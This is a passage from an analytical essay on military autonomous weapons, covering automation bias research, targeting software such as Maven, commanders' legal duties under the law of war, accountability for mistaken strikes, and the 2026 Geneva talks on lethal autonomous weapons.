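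In a 2000 experiment with a simulated flight task, Skitka and colleagues found that training people about automation bias reduced errors of commission but not of omission. Pairs made both kinds of error about as often as people working alone. A second officer can still catch a mistyped setting by comparing it with a written order, but one who watches the same screen may trust it as much as the first officer does.

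Exercises with deliberate faults seem to make people check automated advice more. In 2008 Bahner, Hüper and Manzey tested 24 people on a simulated industrial plant with an automated aid for diagnosing faults. Those who had seen the aid fail during training checked its advice more thoroughly afterwards, but some still followed wrong advice. The study was small, and none of the participants were soldiers. For the radar-hunting munition, organisers could run an exercise with a decoy that fools the seeker, an outdated search-area border and a cut-off that fails, without telling the staff which fault to expect.

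More realistic evidence supports better displays. In 2006 McGuirl and Sarter tested 30 instructor pilots in a flight simulator with an aid that detected ice on the aircraft. Half knew only the aid's overall reliability, while the others also saw a continually updated estimate of its confidence. The pilots who saw the updates stalled less often and were more likely to reverse a response that wasn't working. But a confidence display helps only if its figures are accurate. Displaying the scores of the Air Force's overconfident missile-detection program would have made matters worse.

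The display should also show what mode the weapon is in and what the next command will do. Scharre's account of the F/A-18 shootdown strongly supports this, but one accident can't show how many errors a clearer display would prevent.

Time to question a recommendation helps most when people use it to think for themselves. In a 2021 online experiment with 199 people, Buçinca and colleagues tested several ways to make users stop and think, such as having them decide before they saw the AI's answer or making them wait for it. These designs reduced over-reliance compared with showing the AI's recommendation and an explanation. Users liked the most effective designs least, so a force that asked its operators which interface they preferred might choose a less effective one. The West Point experiment also had every participant answer before receiving advice, which may have made automation bias look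 rarer than it would be with a system that shows its recommendation first.

This remedy is difficult to apply because targeting software is often valued for its speed. Kahn and colleagues cite a finding that twenty people using Maven could match the performance of a targeting cell of more than two thousand from the 2003 Iraq war. The Decoder reports that the system suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day of the Iran war. If twenty people divided those equally over a twelve-hour shift, each target would get about fourteen minutes of one person's attention. In September, witnesses told Congress that human approval may not be enough to ensure control over AI-enabled decisions (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*).

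Since the Minab strike, Central Command, the Pentagon's Maven office and Palantir, which makes the Maven software, have made dozens of changes to it. The Yeshiva World, relaying Bloomberg, reports that Maven can now reassess the underlying intelligence and flag inconsistencies, and that staff must review planned targets more thoroughly before a strike. But the software still can't correct the military's main intelligence databases by itself. The changes address the reported causes, though no published results show whether they reduce errors. The military could test this by planting outdated records in an exercise and counting how many the staff catch with and without the new features.

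Most of these remedies have to be applied before launch with the radar-hunting munition. The commander's staff could write down their estimate of what is in the rectangle before they see the munition's test figures, then ask someone who did not plan the mission to look for reasons to cancel it. Nobody has published a trial of this procedure with an autonomous weapon, but it would take the brigade perhaps half an hour.

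## Is a commander's confidence enough in law, and who answers for a mistake?

A commander whose trust in a weapon matches the evidence can still use it unlawfully. The law of war limits what she may attack and how much harm she may do to civilians, and requires her to check both beforehand, but it has no rule about how confident she must be. Her confidence matters mainly because a court or an inquiry would consider what she believed when she launched the weapon and whether she had good reasons to believe it.

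### What a commander must know before launch

The main rules are in Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions. The United States has not joined the treaty but accepts its rules on distinction and proportionality as binding custom, as Charles Trumbull, a former State Department lawyer, explains in the Lieber Institute's *Addressing Uncertainty in the Use of Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2025).

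*Distinction* means directing attacks only at combatants and military objectives. An object is a military objective if it contributes effectively to military action and its destruction would bring a definite advantage in the circumstances at the time. An enemy air-defence radar will almost certainly still qualify two hours after launch, but a phone tower may not, because it is a target only while the enemy uses it. The commander therefore needs to know whether everything that fits her target description is a lawful target, whether that could change before the cut-off, and how often the seeker misidentifies something else as a match.

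*Proportionality* forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage. Trumbull imagines a weapon that searches a hundred square miles for tanks over 24 hours. If it finds a tank in an open field where fighting is under way, civilians are unlikely to be nearby, but they may well be if the tank is driving through a town. The commander therefore has to know enough about the whole area to exclude the places where a strike would cause excessive harm.

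*Precautions* include doing everything feasible to verify targets and choosing weapons and methods that reduce harm to civilians. A commander may have to use an available drone to photograph the rectangle before launch, but this check may not be feasible if the only drone is needed to protect troops under fire.

Attackers must also cancel or suspend an attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not military or that the harm would be excessive. One could argue that a commander breaks no rule if she can't call off a munition because it has no radio link. But if she had a version with a link that would have worked equally well, choosing the one she couldn't recall may itself have been a failure of precaution.

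### How much doubt the law allows

The law requires combatants to make reasonable, good-faith assessments from the information they have or reasonably should have at the time. It does not require certainty or set a percentage for how confident they must be. Trumbull writes that combatants are not strictly liable, meaning harm to civilians does not by itself prove a violation. The UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia applied a similar test to proportionality in its 2003 judgment against the Bosnian Serb general Stanislav Galić, asking whether a reasonably well-informed person in the attacker's position could have expected excessive civilian casualties.

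Under what is often called the reasonable-commander standard, a court judges a decision from the viewpoint of a reasonable commander with the information available at the time. A commander who carefully studied the area where the weapon would operate therefore does not become a criminal because a family later drove into it. Wilful ignorance does not excuse her, because she is responsible for what she should have known as well as what she knew.

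The standard doesn't settle how much risk is reasonable. Along the coast in the earlier example, about 30 in 100 of the munition's matches would be wrong. A commander who knew this and launched anyway would have trouble claiming that she had done everything feasible to verify her targets, especially if an operator could have checked each match. With 1 wrong match in 100, most lawyers would probably accept her judgement. At some error rates in between, reasonable commanders will disagree, and they have few court decisions to guide them.

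Limits on how a weapon is used can change the answer even if the weapon itself does not improve. Trumbull describes an imaginary drone that recognises 99 per cent of armoured vehicles but mistakes 10 per cent of school buses for them. He suggests flying it at night, when children are unlikely to be on the buses, and keeping it at least 500 feet from schools, where the buses are usually parked. In a town with 40 buses, the drone would make four mistakes on average if it examined every bus once. If 38 of the buses were parked at schools overnight, it would examine only the other two, and the average would fall to 0.2.

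He concludes that the operator may then have enough confidence to launch without knowing where or when the weapon will strike. That seems right if the facts hold, but the confidence depends entirely on local knowledge. In a town where drivers take the buses home, the school boundary would protect very little. An empty bus is still a civilian object, so flying at night reduces the deaths from a mistake but does not make the bus a lawful target.

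It is harder to decide whether to judge the launch as a whole or each strike separately. Suppose the commander launches four munitions at four radars. Three radars are in empty fields, and the fourth is beside a block of flats, where a strike would probably kill 20 people. She might argue that the launch as a whole is justified because destroying the four radars gives the aircraft a safe route. But if each strike is judged separately, the benefit of destroying the fourth radar has to justify all 20 deaths, and that benefit may be small once the other three radars are gone.

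Britain and several other states declared, when they joined the treaty, that they would assess the military advantage of an attack as a whole. That helps the commander's argument, but it doesn't excuse her from precautions. If she knows about the flats and can exclude them from the search area without losing the route, she has to do so. The case is more difficult if she knows that some radars are near housing, but not which ones.

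### The case for deciding at activation

Robert Work, the former deputy secretary of defense, thinks a well-informed human decision to start an attack is enough. Work proposed seven principles for American forces, which in condensed form are:

1. A responsible human chain of command guides and oversees every use of the weapon, and sets its objectives, rules of engagement and limits.
2. Only humans decide to start a sequence of actions that may kill people. This includes the decision to activate an autonomous weapon.
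3. Humans can't transfer responsibility for the use of force to machines, and weapons do not make legal determinations.
4. Anyone who authorises, directs or operates the weapon must have sufficient information about its expected performance, the doctrine for its use, the target, the environment and the context, such as whether noncombatants are in the area.
5. Once a human has started the sequence, the weapon may complete it without further oversight, within authorised limits.
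6. The use of force involves appropriate human judgement if it is part of a sequence tied directly to a deliberate human decision to carry out a lawful attack. Supervision during the attack is discretionary.
7. Commanders must act on evidence that a weapon is not performing as expected or is breaking the rules, and someone must investigate any unintended engagement against noncombatants.

The fourth principle is the most demanding. A commander who has never seen the test conditions, or has no recent report on shipping, would not satisfy it, however sure she felt. But Work doesn't say how much information is "sufficient", so the word is as vague as "sufficient confidence" in the American directive.

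The fifth and sixth principles depend on the fourth. A weapon may finish an attack alone because a person has already judged that the attack is lawful. The sixth principle applies only to lawful attacks, so it can't show that an attack is lawful. If the commander sent the munition over the coast without looking at the shipping, her decision would be deliberate, but she would have no sound basis for thinking the attack lawful. Some work also accepts that if a step in the attack is significantly uncertain, humans must take responsibility for the range of outcomes.

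The best argument for this position is a comparison with other weapons. Work notes that half the bombs American aircraft dropped on Germany in the Second World War landed more than 3,300 feet from their aim points. He worries that a rule requiring people to supervise every step would push commanders back towards less precise weapons. He also cites an analysis of the war in Afghanistan, which found that misidentified targets caused about half of the civilian casualties inflicted by US forces and that humans made most of those mistakes.

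The United States made a related argument in a 2018 working paper for the Geneva talks, that autonomous functions can help carry out a commander's intentions. If the brigade fires ordinary shells at a radar's last known position and the radar has moved, the shells will still land there, perhaps on a house. The munition would search for the radar, which is what the commander wanted to hit. Autonomy makes it harder for her to predict where the munition will strike, but it may bring the result closer to her intention.

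These arguments show that a ban on all uncertainty would make little sense, but not that any particular autonomous weapon is accurate enough. The Afghan figure can't be compared with a seeker's error rate because it gives the causes of the casualties, not how often people made mistakes.

### The case for stricter limits

The ICRC's *A Key Opportunity to Prevent the Development of Unacceptable Autonomous Weapons* (2026) warns that users of autonomous weapons "likely will not know who or what will be struck", or when and where. If they can't anticipate the effects, they can't limit them as the law of war requires. The ICRC therefore wanted states to keep two parts of the July draft from the Geneva talks. One prohibited the use of lethal autonomous weapons whose effects users can't anticipate and limit as that law requires. The other required the functions that identify, select and engage targets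 to be adequately predictable and reliable.

In August the UN and the ICRC jointly called for a ban on weapons whose operator can't predict the outcome of using force, according to Jurist's *Autonomous weapons prompt renewed push for binding global rules* (2026). It makes more sense to read this as requiring operators to predict the kind of target, the place, the time and the likely harm than the exact object the weapon hits. Requiring them to predict the exact object would ban almost every autonomous weapon, including the radar-hunting munition. But the ICRC also proposes restricting autonomous weapons to military objectives by nature, such as radars, tanks and warships, which would be pointless if it wanted to ban them all.

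On that reading, the munition could meet the test in open desert but not over a busy port. Since 2021, however, the ICRC has also recommended limiting autonomous weapons to situations where no civilians or civilian objects are present. A rectangle containing one village would not qualify unless the commander excluded the village.

The ICRC wants to ban autonomous weapons that target people. It finds it hard to imagine realistic combat in which such a weapon would not create a significant risk of violations, because a sensor would have to recognise civilians and also fighters who are wounded, sick or surrendering. A sensor can identify a radar fairly well from its signal, but a person's shape or movements give much less evidence of whether the law protects them.

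Human Rights Watch (2026) emphasised the human role most and urged states to keep the draft's paragraph on it. The underlying objection is that confidence in a class of attacks can't replace judgement about each one. The commander may have good reason to believe that 99 in 100 matches will be right, but she can't tell from that figure whether a boy has climbed onto the radar truck to look at the antenna. A person watching a video feed might see him and hold fire. The munition would follow its settings, and the commander would have made her judgement an hour before the boy arrived.

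Work's side can answer that ordinary weapons create the same problem, since a missile crew that fires at a radar two hundred miles away won't see the boy either. Trumbull notes that circumstances can change while a long-range weapon is in flight, and the law does not ban such weapons for that reason.

The comparison is fair for a short flight to a known target. It becomes less convincing as the search gets longer and wider, because the missile crew can study one site, while the commander in the radar case has to make a judgement that covers six hundred square kilometres and two hours. Critics can also point out that she has alternatives. If an operator with a video feed could confirm each match without much hindering the mission, the fact that missiles sometimes fly without such a check is a poor reason to omit it.

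Having a person judge every strike would not always help either, because the operator may have only the weapon's own data or no time to review it. The two sides would probably agree about most attacks on radars in uninhabited areas. They disagree most about targeting people, attacking near civilians, and whether a commander's own assessment is enough protection or states also need binding limits.

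### Human control as responsible command

Some governments would define human control through the chain of command. Digital Watch's *Chair summary highlights GGE on LAWS’ work* describes an earlier summary of the Geneva talks by their chair. The chair suggested a possible basis for consensus: people must apply the law of war through a chain of responsible command and control. A human operator or commander would exercise judgement over the operational context, including by setting constraints. According to a United Nations transcript of later talks, Greece said that autonomous weapons should remain subject to human judgement and control under an appropriate human chain of command.

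This definition suits armed forces because it doesn't require anyone to steer the weapon. A general controls a division without aiming its rifles, and she is responsible for the orders she gives. The definition also helps investigators after a mistake, since they can find out who set the target, the area and the time.

But a chain of command also relies on soldiers, who must refuse a clearly criminal order and can go to prison for obeying it. A munition can't refuse an order, so its commander must make up for that with better information, tighter limits or a means of stopping the weapon. If responsible command requires only a signed order, a commander could have full control on paper of a weapon whose behaviour she can't predict.

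The campaign group Stop Killer Robots (2026) made a similar point in March. It welcomed draft language saying that responsibility can't pass to machines, but argued that responsibility is meaningful only if people have meaningful control over the weapon. Otherwise, the chain of command would mostly serve to identify someone to blame.

### Who answers for a mistake

Three kinds of responsibility can follow a mistaken strike, and each has its own test.

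**Criminal liability** falls on individuals and depends on what they knew or intended. Under the statute of the International Criminal Court, which the United States has not joined, it is a war crime to attack civilians intentionally, or to launch an attack knowing that it will cause them clearly excessive harm. The tribunal for the former Yugoslavia also accepted recklessness for attacks on civilians, but ordinary carelessness is not enough for a conviction in either court. A commander can also be guilty of failing to prevent or punish her subordinates' crimes. A munition can't commit a crime, so this rule would apply only if one of them did, for example by deliberately entering a hospital's position as a target.

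Military discipline covers disobedience and neglect of duty. Under American military law, a court-martial can punish dereliction of duty even when it results only from negligence. Commanders can also use lesser measures, such as a reprimand or removal from a post.

**State responsibility** doesn't depend on finding a guilty person. A state answers for violations by its armed forces even when they exceeded their orders, and it may owe compensation. However, an accident is not always a violation.

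An attack can breach the rules of engagement and the law of war without being a war crime. In 2015 an American gunship destroyed a hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, killing 42 people, after its crew mistook the hospital for another building. The military investigation found breaches of both sets of rules, but no war crime, because nobody had meant to strike a hospital. Sixteen people received disciplinary or administrative measures, and none faced criminal charges.

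The table applies these tests to four cases with the radar-hunting munition.

| Case | Criminal liability | Military discipline | State responsibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use inside the domain, unforeseeable failure | None | None if the commander took appropriate care | Probably none under the law of war |
| Use outside the domain | Possible if the user knew of a serious danger to civilians | Likely, even if the munition hits the right target | Yes, if the strike or the lack of checks broke the law of war |
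| Breach of the rules of engagement only | No war crime | Likely for anyone who disobeyed or was careless | None under the law of war |
| Faulty official assurance | Unlikely for a commander who reasonably relied on it | Possible for the officials who gave it | Likely if the state could have discovered the fault with proper checks |

In the first case, suppose a chip from a bad batch fails in a way no test had revealed, and the munition dives onto a farm and kills two people. The commander had read the test summary, checked the area and kept to the approved conditions. No one has a guilty mind, and if the testing was sound, it is hard to identify a rule that anyone broke.

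If tests found that the seeker makes 1 wrong match in 100, however, a wrong match is foreseeable, and the commander accepted that risk when she launched. Whether she was entitled to accept it depends on what was in the area. Work's seventh principle requires an investigation, and a commander who learns from it that the chip failed and then launches another munition from the same batch would have a much weaker defence.

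In the second case, the officer with forty successful desert flights sends his munition over the port, where it strikes a ferry. He ignored the limits of the approval, so he could face discipline even if the munition had hit an enemy radar. But leaving the domain of use does not automatically break the law of war, as the successful strike in freezing fog showed. To prove a war crime, prosecutors would need to show more than misplaced confidence. If he honestly believed that the munition would ignore ferries, he did not intend to hit one, though a court that accepts recklessness might convict him if he had read a warning about ships' radars and dismissed it. The state would find it harder to avoid responsibility, because it could have prevented the strike with feasible checks, and his disobedience would not excuse it.

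In the third case, the earlier strike too close to the neutral border broke headquarters' order but not the law of war. The officer who worked from the outdated order may have been negligent, and so may the commander if she was supposed to check his work. The neutral country might complain, but a country doesn't owe compensation for breaking its own orders that are stricter than the law.

In the fourth case, the most troubling for the commander, the test summary reports 1 wrong match in 100, but testers found 1 in 10 over water and an official left that result out. She launches over a lake and the munition hits a tour boat. She can reasonably rely on an official summary because she can't repeat the tests herself. Her defence would be weaker if another brigade had told her about wrong matches over water, because she would have had reason to question the summary.

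Responsibility shifts towards the official, but he may not bear all of it. He could be disciplined for carelessness, or prosecuted for a false statement if he lied. To convict him of a war crime, prosecutors would have to connect a decision in an office to a particular strike years later and prove that he had the necessary state of mind. The state is in a worse position than either person, because its own officials had the missing result and it can hardly argue that checking was not feasible. The reported errors behind the Minab strike raise a similar issue, though they involved an outdated database rather than a faulty test summary.

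Critics call the difficulty of convicting anyone an accountability gap, and Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) notes that Human Rights Watch had warned about it earlier. The gap exists in criminal law, but Kunduz shows that autonomous weapons did not create it. They may widen it by spreading decisions among more people, each of whom can say they relied on someone else. State responsibility would cover more of these cases, but victims often have no court in which to claim it. After the Vincennes shot down Flight 655, the United States agreed in 1996 to pay $61.8 million to the victims' families without accepting legal liability.

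### What the Geneva talks agreed

The expert group on lethal autonomous weapons, which meets under the UN's Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, met formally for 30 days between 2024 and 2026 to draft elements of a possible instrument. It adopted its report by consensus on 4 September. The elements are not legally binding, and states did not decide whether to turn them into a treaty.

The report describes a lethal autonomous weapon as a combination of weapons and technological components "capable of identifying, selecting, and engaging a target", with loss of life, without intervention by a human operator. According to a United Nations transcript, the chair confirmed before the adoption that a weapon given a class of targets is still covered by this description, so the radar-hunting munition would count if its strikes can kill people.

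In *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026), Sari warns that the words "operating together" could also cover sensors and software that only sometimes feed data to a weapon. States might then have to review those components as parts of a weapon. Such reviews could help when assurance is faulty, because the error may lie in a database or a distant sensor, but it is unclear whether states intended the words to cover these components.

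The wording on predictability became weaker. *US and Russia Led Efforts to Drop 'Human Review Safeguards'* (Yu, 2026) relays a Washington Post report, based on anonymous sources, that American and Russian diplomats led the removal, in the last 15 hours, of language requiring "predictable and reliable" operation. A requirement that humans review AI-selected targets before an attack also disappeared. The State Department and the Russian foreign ministry did not respond to the newspaper. Austria gave this account some public support by complaining of important deletions and last-minute changes by a few delegations, according to the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, a transcript of a preparatory meeting.

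| Subject | What states agreed |
|---|---|
| Predictability | Measures to reduce risk rest on a requirement that people can understand the weapon's use and anticipated effects in different circumstances |
| Limits of use | In 2023 the group agreed that states should limit the types of target and the duration and scope of operations |
| Human control | "Control and human judgment" is required to ensure compliance with the law that applies in armed conflict |

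The entries on predictability and human control follow the chair's summary of the 2026 report in the United Nations transcript. The entry on limits comes from Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems adopts 2023 report*.

Understanding a weapon's effects is a lower standard than being able to rely on them. The commander understands that the munition would get about 30 matches in 100 wrong along the crowded coast. She could not have called that reliable under the deleted wording. The existing law of war may still forbid the launch, but the new text gives her less help in deciding.

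States also disagree about what the wording on control means. According to the United Nations transcript, Turkey said before the report's adoption that it interprets "control and human judgment" as setting no new legal standard and not requiring constant direct control. Russia says that each state should choose its own forms of control. A commander's government could therefore accept the text without changing its requirements.

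Human Rights Watch judged in *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) that the report did not reflect all the progress in the talks but was a sufficient basis for negotiating a treaty. Jurist reported that campaigners counted 98 states that supported a binding instrument or were open to negotiating one. But the convention works by consensus, so any one state can block a decision.

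The convention's review conference ended in Geneva on 21 November without a mandate to negotiate a treaty. Løvold (2026) reports in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* that at around two in the morning, delegates were considering a text to "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected, and by half past three "negotiate" had become "elaborate" and the reference to prohibitions and restrictions had gone.

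The expert group will work on the instrument in 2027 and 2028, and states will decide afterwards whether to make it binding. Switzerland, whose ambassador presided, called the result a significant step forward, while the ICRC regretted the lack of a clear mandate to negotiate binding rules. Løvold thinks states serious about such rules will have to pursue them outside the convention. A treaty made elsewhere could avoid the veto, but it would bind only the states that joined, and the United States and Russia would probably stay out.
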